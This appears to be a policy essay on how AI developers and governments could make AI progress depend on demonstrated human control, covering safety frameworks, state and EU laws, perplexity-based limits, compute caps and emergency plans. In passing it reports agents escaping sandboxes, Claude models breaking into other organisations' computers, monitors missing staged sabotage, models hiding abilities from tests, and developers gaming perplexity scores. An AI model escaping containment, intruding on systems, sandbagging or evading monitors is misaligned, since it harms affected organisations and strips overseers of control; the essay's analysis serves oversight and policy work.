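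On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described the evidence about Astra as preliminary and set out work on alignment, securing research environments and monitoring models' written reasoning. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company believed, after further tests, that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI later released it as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger safeguards.

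In one respect, the threshold worked as it should. OpenAI acted when it could no longer show that the model was below the threshold, 25 days before there was proof that the model was above it. A company that waited for proof would have spent those days developing a Critical model under weaker safeguards. But the pause covered only some internal activities, and OpenAI itself judged when its safeguards were good enough to continue. The threshold established that Astra needed more protection, but not how much evidence of protection was enough.

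### Google DeepMind's safety case reviews

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" and uses regular early warning tests to see whether a model is approaching one. Before releasing a model that has reached a level, the company reviews a safety case, which has to show that the risks are manageable. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the company also requires this review before large-scale internal use.

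Google DeepMind's framework also addresses loss of control more fully than OpenAI's. It includes an exploratory set of levels for a model's ability to reason about how to get around human control, and it treats automated monitoring of the model's reasoning as an early safeguard. Its safety case for a given model therefore depends on a kind of monitoring that OpenAI considers less and less reliable. A safety case can also rest on an assumption the company has not demonstrated, as the outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case found.

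All three companies have reserved the option to do less if their competitors do less. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it says so publicly and judges that this will not meaningfully increase the overall risk. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its use of its own framework might depend on whether others adopted similar measures. A company can therefore set aside an evidence-based threshold because of what a competitor does, and better measurement of control would not prevent this.

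### What the laws require

Governments have mostly built on these frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act.

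| Rule | Evidence of control it asks for | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A published framework, summaries of risk assessments, incident reports within 15 days | Mainly the developer, with reports going to state officials |
| New York, RAISE Act | A published framework, incident reports within 72 hours | The developer and a new state office |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Broadly similar to the other two states | An independent auditor every year from 2028 |
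| EU code of practice | A report to regulators, before release, arguing that the risks are acceptable | Outside evaluators in most cases, and the EU's AI Office |

SB 53 deals with control more directly than the table shows. A large developer's framework must cover the risk that models used internally will get around the developer's oversight, and the developer must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of internal use. But the law doesn't limit how often oversight may fail or specify how to measure failures, so a developer could comply by accurately describing a weak method.

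The incident reports required by SB 53 are also narrow in scope. The law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. It counts a model's deception of its developer to defeat controls or monitoring only if this happens outside a test designed to bring it out and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that breaks into another organisation's computers, as Claude models did in 2026, may meet neither description. The reports will therefore give California a poor basis for estimating how often control fails.

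New York adds an office in its Department of Financial Services that will examine large developers' evidence, assess the developers and publish yearly reports. The Paypers (2026) reported in *New York RAISE Act* that the state has already opened registration for these developers. The bill that the legislature first passed would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version, negotiated with the governor, dropped that ban and moved closer to California's law.

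Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The audits' value will depend on what auditors examine. An auditor who only checked whether a company followed its own framework would have caught the 11 months without classifiers, but would not have flagged a framework that promised too little. Auditors could find errors in the argument itself if they could see survey questions and interview staff, as METR did.

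The EU code requires the most. Companies that sign it must assess loss of control as one of four specified risks, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, with a safety margin, and explain to the AI Office why a model falls within it. They must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold, much as anyone reporting an empirical bound has to state its conditions. Companies should also involve independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

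### What happens when the evidence falls short

In California, a developer that fails to publish its framework, breaks it, misses a reporting deadline or makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk faces a fine of up to $1 million. New York's fines also reach $1 million for a first violation. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that the main duties cover, and far less for the leading developers. California exempts false statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, which would probably cover an honest error like the miscounted answer in Anthropic's survey.

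Neither state can block a model's release on the grounds that the evidence of human control is weak. A developer could publish a framework, follow it exactly, report that its monitors miss half of all staged attempts, and still release the model. Its reputation would probably suffer, and the disclosure might lead lawmakers to act, which is the purpose of what Casper and colleagues call process regulation. An Illinois audit could make the same weakness public with more authority. But an annual audit may come many months after a release, when the company may already have replaced the model.

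Under the EU code, a company that finds a model's risks unacceptable is not supposed to go ahead with it until it has reduced them. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can also require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the company proposes the level of acceptable risk, and the AI Office would have to show that the level was too lax or the evidence too weak. In the earlier example, one company could set its limit at 0.05 severe events a year and another at 0.5, and both could submit a well-argued report about the same monitors. Under the looser limit, the monitors could miss about 72 per cent of attempts and still pass.

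## Policies that make AI progress or use depend on demonstrated control

When each company chooses its own limit, two companies can reach opposite decisions about the same monitors. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed "common limits" in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers would commit not to cross these limits until people had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. The improvement would have to be a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Pachocki expects chain-of-thought monitoring to keep getting weaker.

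Under a common limit, developers would stop at an agreed point and stay there until somebody had demonstrated better oversight. This would reverse the default under today's company frameworks, where a developer mostly carries on until its own tests suggest that a model needs stronger safeguards.

### Perplexity as a common scale

Developers can share a limit only if they share a way of measuring capability. Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Let p₁ be the probability it gave to the token that actually came first, p₂ to the one that came second, and so on through a text of N tokens. Then

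log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Researchers measure pretraining loss on a base model, at the end of pretraining and before any reinforcement learning. A perfect predictor would score 0. At a loss of 0.69, the model gives the correct token an average probability of 50 per cent (geometric mean), and at 0.99 about 37 per cent.

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that OpenAI's scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and that a model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. A limit at 0.70 would therefore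 be a guess about where the danger starts, and cautious developers would want a wide safety margin.

They would also have to agree quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to OpenAI's scores and found that they had fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times the earlier rate of 0.022. At the new rate, the step from 0.76 to 0.70 takes less than five months instead of almost three years. The trend comes from only 13 models, and OpenAI admits that it tested them on a small amount of text. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI risk, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

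### Two scores for the same text

A model's log-perplexity also depends on how its developer divides text into tokens. Davidmanheim objected to the proposal because Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict the same text equally well, so that the negative log-probabilities add up to 700 for each. If one divides the text into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,400, they score 0.70 and 0.50. Under a limit of 0.68, the first developer could carry on and the second would have to stop.

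Dividing the total by the number of characters would solve this, because both models would then get the same score. OpenAI staff replied that the adjustment was not hard and that they had not made a specific proposal. Davidmanheim answered that people who want a common rule in good faith should not leave it to their rivals to explain why the rule is unfair.

Choosing the test text is a harder problem. OpenAI tested on its own code, which a rival's model might predict badly only because it had never seen similar code. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could fairly easily assemble a shared test for all the leading companies. Until one exists, only the slopes of different companies' curves are comparable. Developers could still agree on a maximum percentage fall in loss per year, which would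 not require a common scale. But this would keep the leading developer ahead, so the others would have little reason to sign.

### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve. He called Pachocki's data a valuable contribution. He also called loss an excellent research tool, because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

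One is that loss misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site, lists Kaplan's examples, with each model's score on an index of general capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

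A limit of 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the clearly more capable model. Three versions of Claude Sonnet show the same thing on a smaller scale, with nearly identical losses but index scores that rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

Kaplan also warns that developers can change the number by how they arrange training or format the test. Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example. A developer could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, but it would have infinite perplexity, because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero. That would be easy to notice, but a milder version might be harder to see. Suppose a model scores 0.70, and its developer trains it to give the correct token a probability of only one in 22,000 on one token in every hundred. Each of those tokens then contributes 10 to the sum, and the score rises to 0.79. A limit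 would tempt companies to make their models look worse than they are, whereas ordinary benchmarks tempt them to do the opposite.

The remaining drawback is serious. A limit on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be the more dangerous route. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning can give models more control over their written reasoning, so a limit on pretraining might weaken the monitoring that people are supposed to be improving in the meantime. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports Anthropic's related point that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways of training.

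In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much AI progress would continue under a limit on loss. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity whose weights anyone can download, capability rose 52 per cent as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with an interval from 35 to 75 per cent. If the result carries over to the leading companies, a year under the limit would bring about as much progress as six months without it. Ivanov is unsure that it does, particularly once developers have no other way to improve their models and put all their effort into raising capability at a fixed loss.

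Kaplan instead proposes tracking general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also plans to share data with OpenAI and others. The ability to evade monitoring is the most relevant to control, but it may also be the easiest to measure wrongly, because a model that recognises a test can hide it. Davidmanheim strongly agrees that a limit on pretraining alone is not enough, but still thinks perplexity is harder to game than most other measures. Developers would probably have to track both perplexity and measures like Kaplan's, and stop if either reached its limit.

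### The missing milestone

Nobody has yet agreed what would allow developers to pass the first limit. The phrase "a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring" names a tool but doesn't specify how well it has to work. A testable milestone would need to specify what the monitor must catch, from which models, and how often. For example, the monitor might have to miss no more than 1 per cent of staged acts of sabotage, with 95 per cent confidence. By the rule of three, a monitor that caught all of about 300 staged acts would pass.

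That test would use models at the limit, though, and the decision is about more capable ones. Suppose a monitor misses 0.25 per cent of attempts by models that score 0.80, 0.5 per cent at 0.75 and 1 per cent at 0.70. The monitor meets the milestone, but if the pattern continues, it will miss 2 per cent at 0.65. A better milestone would therefore cap both the miss rate and how fast it rises. Meeting it would still demonstrate only oversight, so developers would have to show separately that they can stop a model in time when the monitor raises an alarm.

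The most damaging objection comes from Zach Stein-Perlman, who commented on Davidmanheim's post that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, even if it is, and that nobody is likely to find out soon. If he is right, a common limit would either become a prohibition or last only until a company lost patience. Larsen and colleagues are less worried because they think there are already good reasons to slow down, but those reasons don't settle when to start again.

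### Limits relative to people

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, endorsed shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They give keeping people in control as the reason both for these limits and for continuing to build AI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, summarises the post's two principles, which are that the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that developers should have to show they have enough safeguards before passing each limit.

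This kind of limit restricts the capability gap. Perplexity, which the post calls OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ", is a poor measure of that gap. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models. By this measure, AI overtook people years ago, when it could do very little else. The post also says the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is a much better criterion. But as Constantin points out, the post does not say where that limit should be, who would check that companies keep to it, or what would happen if a company broke it.

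According to the post, OpenAI stopped both training and testing its strongest models in September because an AI agent had broken out of its sandbox, and it did so "at a real competitive cost". *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company had already paused frontier training efforts in August after a similar escape. These pauses show that a leading developer can stop. But both followed an incident, whereas a common limit is supposed to work before anything has gone wrong, and OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when to resume.

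### Embedded evaluators and a speed limit

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants governments to regulate the pace of AI progress. In the first of two essays, he proposed that companies host evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. The second essay, from the end of November, sets out five principles for legislation. Three concern evidence: risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. The other two are a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and pacing of frontier AI development in general.

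Amodei wants a federal law to set minimum requirements that states can exceed in most areas. He also argues that a company that complies with the law should still be liable for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. This matters for any limit based on evidence, because a company that is shielded from liability once it passes a test has no reason to look for dangers the test missed. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

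Anthropic has started to apply some of these policies to itself. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that the company has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

A two-week wait has a greater effect as AI development speeds up. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 60 days and cannot work on the next one during the wait. The cycle lengthens to 74 days, so the developer makes 19 per cent fewer models a year. If AI later shortens the cycle to three days, the wait lengthens it to 17, and the developer makes 82 per cent fewer. The wait limits development to 26 generations a year, however fast the work becomes. In Li and colleagues' model of an intelligence explosion,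 a fixed delay like this ruled out infinite growth in a finite time.

The 14-day waiting rule does not limit how much more capable each generation is, and a developer could keep using the previous model during the wait. The wait also ends after 14 days whatever the tests have found. To make progress depend on control, the developer would have to extend the wait until its tests of the new model were satisfactory.

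The American government has taken up part of this agenda. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. Altman, quoted by Mowshowitz, says that AI companies agreed under the accord to establish standards and best practices for safer systems, and that discussing perplexity could help. An agreement to establish standards is a useful place to negotiate a common limit, but negotiators would still have to decide on the limit and the milestone.

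### Moving computing power away from research

Developers could also limit what goes into AI research and leave the results alone. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a cap on the share of a company's computing power that it uses to make AI more capable. The company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that do not, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An independent auditor would check them. The plan includes an invented example of a company before and after the change:

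| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing capabilities | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Under the plan, the company can sell the computing power it no longer uses for research. In the example, the computing power available to customers more than doubles, which would reduce the commercial loss.

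In a blog version of the plan, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think this delay would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, so governments would have to use the year to set up something more durable. The cap is not tied to a milestone, but it could provide time to develop one. The example company would also have almost three times as much computing power for safety and other research that does not advance capabilities.

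Anthropic already publishes how it divides its computing power, one of the three measures it introduced in September, but readers cannot check the figures without an auditor. Anthropic says it would expect the figures to change if companies coordinated on the pace of AI progress.

### Competition, self-scoring and hidden work

The obvious objection to these limits is that companies that refuse them will get ahead. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will find out how hard it is to get every leading developer to agree. The usual reply, which OpenAI also makes, is that this is why the rules have to be shared. Amodei responds to worries about China by saying that the United States has other ways to hold it back and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. His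 argument depends on the lead lasting, so it would be weaker if someone stole the leading models. This is presumably one reason Anthropic is delaying a training run to improve security.

Mowshowitz distrusts Anthropic's competitive strategy for a different reason. Amodei hopes that a leading company with good practices will lead its rivals to adopt the same standard. Mowshowitz replies that by competing to build superintelligence, the company also gives its rivals a reason to go faster, and he thinks the standard is too low to justify that. He also thinks a company can set a good example from second place, and Amodei concedes that this works to some extent.

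Companies would also be judging themselves, because Pachocki's post does not name anyone to decide whether a developer has reached a limit. Larsen and colleagues would want auditors who could read the training code and data, and could briefly retrain a model to reveal abilities its developer had hidden. Embedded evaluators could do this work. A common limit would require much less disclosure than an assessment of how fast a company is progressing, so the redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic do not show that outsiders could never publish what they found. An evaluator would mainly have to report whether a model was past the limit, which would tell competitors very little.

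Verifying how a company uses its computing power is harder. Dean and Larsen say that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, although further measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all the company's computing power, a company that reported 15 per cent could be using 21 per cent, two fifths more than the cap allows. The attacks that worry them most include using outside computers and mislabelling research that advances capabilities. Both can happen without anyone lying, because the line between capability research and safety research is unclear and everyone has a reason to count borderline work as safety research. They recommend that companies publish the figures where false statements carry real penalties, such as in financial disclosures.

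Some of this verification would be useful whichever limit developers choose. A company can evade almost any limit by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. An audited record of its computing power would make that harder, and would let rivals check a company's claim that it has slowed down.

A limit can also lead to a sudden surge in AI progress later. If developers may not train a model beyond a certain perplexity score but may keep inventing better methods, the methods accumulate. A company that broke the agreement, or someone who stole the methods, could then use them all at once. Larsen and colleagues point out that a cap on computing power has a similar problem, because a company could switch its chips back to research. They still favour a limit on perplexity, because the delay is valuable unless the harm from the later surge outweighs the benefit of the extra time. They would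 favour it much more if it also restricted the build-up of unused methods.

### Limits on what systems may do

If people cannot show that they control a system, they can restrict what it is allowed to do. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That position does not depend on how good AI becomes. The EU's AI Act contains a less absolute restriction. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match from a system that identifies people at a distance until two people have separately confirmed it.

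A limit on an AI's actions can cap the losses it causes, however it behaves. Suppose an online shop lets its AI agent issue up to 200 refunds a day of at most £50 each, and ordinary software blocks anything beyond that. The agent can lose the shop at most £10,000 a day through refunds, even if it is trying to ruin the company. The shop needs evidence only about the software that enforces the limit, which is simple enough to verify formally. If engineers check the refunds every evening, the loss cannot exceed one day's worth.

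Restricting what an AI system may do works for refunds because the harm can be measured in money and happens in one place. It works much less well for advice, because the harm comes when a person acts on the advice, and the restriction doesn't cover that person's actions. Many permitted actions can also add up to something nobody would have permitted. A restriction also gives up more as the system becomes more useful, because a person has to handle every task it rules out.

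Developers can also restrict what a system knows. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of small language models. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them the missing knowledge, and their other abilities hardly suffered. They could still use such information when someone supplied it in the prompt, so the method needs other safeguards. It is also better suited to preventing misuse than to keeping an AI system under control, because a system can resist correction without knowing any biology. The skills it would use, such as programming and planning, are the ones its customers pay for.

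### Preparing for failure

Since no limit is certain to hold, people can also prepare for control to fail. OpenAI's pauses after the escapes of 2026 are one kind of response, but they depended on the company noticing what had happened. Anthropic did not discover one January intrusion until August, too late for an emergency plan triggered by an alarm to help.

A workable plan has to define in advance what counts as an emergency and how to respond to each level of it. The online shop might have three levels. If its agent exceeds its permissions in a test, engineers repair the fault. If the agent does so on live systems, they cut off its access and tell the companies it has affected. If they cannot confirm that it has stopped, they shut down every machine it could have reached and take orders by telephone. With these levels written down, nobody has to decide during an incident whether it is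 bad enough to justify closing the shop.

The last step works only if the shop can still take orders by telephone. Control depends partly on how much disruption stopping a system would cause, so a company that can manage without its AI for a week has more control than one that cannot, even if both use the same system. Practising a shutdown is therefore both a precaution and a way to measure control. If the shop tries it on a quiet Sunday and cannot process a single order, it has found a dependence on the AI that testing the agent would not have revealed.

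Countries need arrangements of this kind with one another, because a government that sees a rival's AI attacking its networks may think the attack was ordered even if nobody ordered it. Amodei welcomed steps the White House took in September towards an incident reporting hotline with China. A hotline could help prevent such a misunderstanding, but it would do little about a failure that left both governments unable to stop the system, which is what Yudkowsky and others worry about most.

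### Prohibition until safety is shown

People who expect the first serious failure to be fatal want to stop development before it can happen. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that people can do so safely and controllably. Hinton signed it. The prohibition would put the whole burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence and take the decision away from developers.

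This is structured like a common limit, since both forbid a step until someone has shown that people can keep control. It also has the same weakness, because scientists who disagree about the danger as much as Hinton and LeCun do may not reach a consensus on any evidence, and the statement does not say how to tell when they have. That is less of a problem for people who think superintelligence should wait indefinitely if necessary. The statement also leaves companies free to continue with weaker systems, so somebody would have to decide when one of those was about to become superintelligent.

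Researchers at MIRI avoid relying on that judgement by setting the limit much earlier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs of more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold California's SB 53 uses to identify large developers. A coalition led by the United States and China would track AI chips and check what their owners used them for. Because better methods achieve the same result with less computing power, the agreement would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. Larsen and Dean list MIRI's plan among the lasting arrangements governments could set up during the year gained by moving computing power away from research.

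A training limit of this kind is easier to check than a model's intentions, but the ban on research is much harder to enforce, because a few people with a good idea do not need a large data centre. The draft acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for it. Amodei opposes a halt because authoritarian states might build AI first and because the world would lose great benefits. An agreement that included China and that inspectors could verify would answer the first objection but not the second. Davidmanheim takes a middle position, arguing that developers should stop all training now, but only until they have agreed on rules.

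### The British and UN initiatives

On 30 November, the day of Altman and Brockman's post, the UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office (November 2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The compact most resembles the parts of Amodei's plan that concern evidence (risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators). Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, but the compact as described contains no limit on the speed of AI progress to prevent this.

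A week earlier, the UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, had called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, November 2026). His proposal is also closer to the proposals for outside checking than to a common limit or a prohibition. Constantin reports that Altman had made a similar request in September, when he told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI.

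Both initiatives could bring in governments that an agreement between American companies would not reach, and either could later adopt a limit tied to a milestone. The difficulty is how far AI could advance before then. If OpenAI's log-perplexity kept falling at its 2026 rate for the year that Guterres allows, it would go from about 0.76 to about 0.60, well past the range in which Pachocki expects capabilities that nobody has yet thought to test for.
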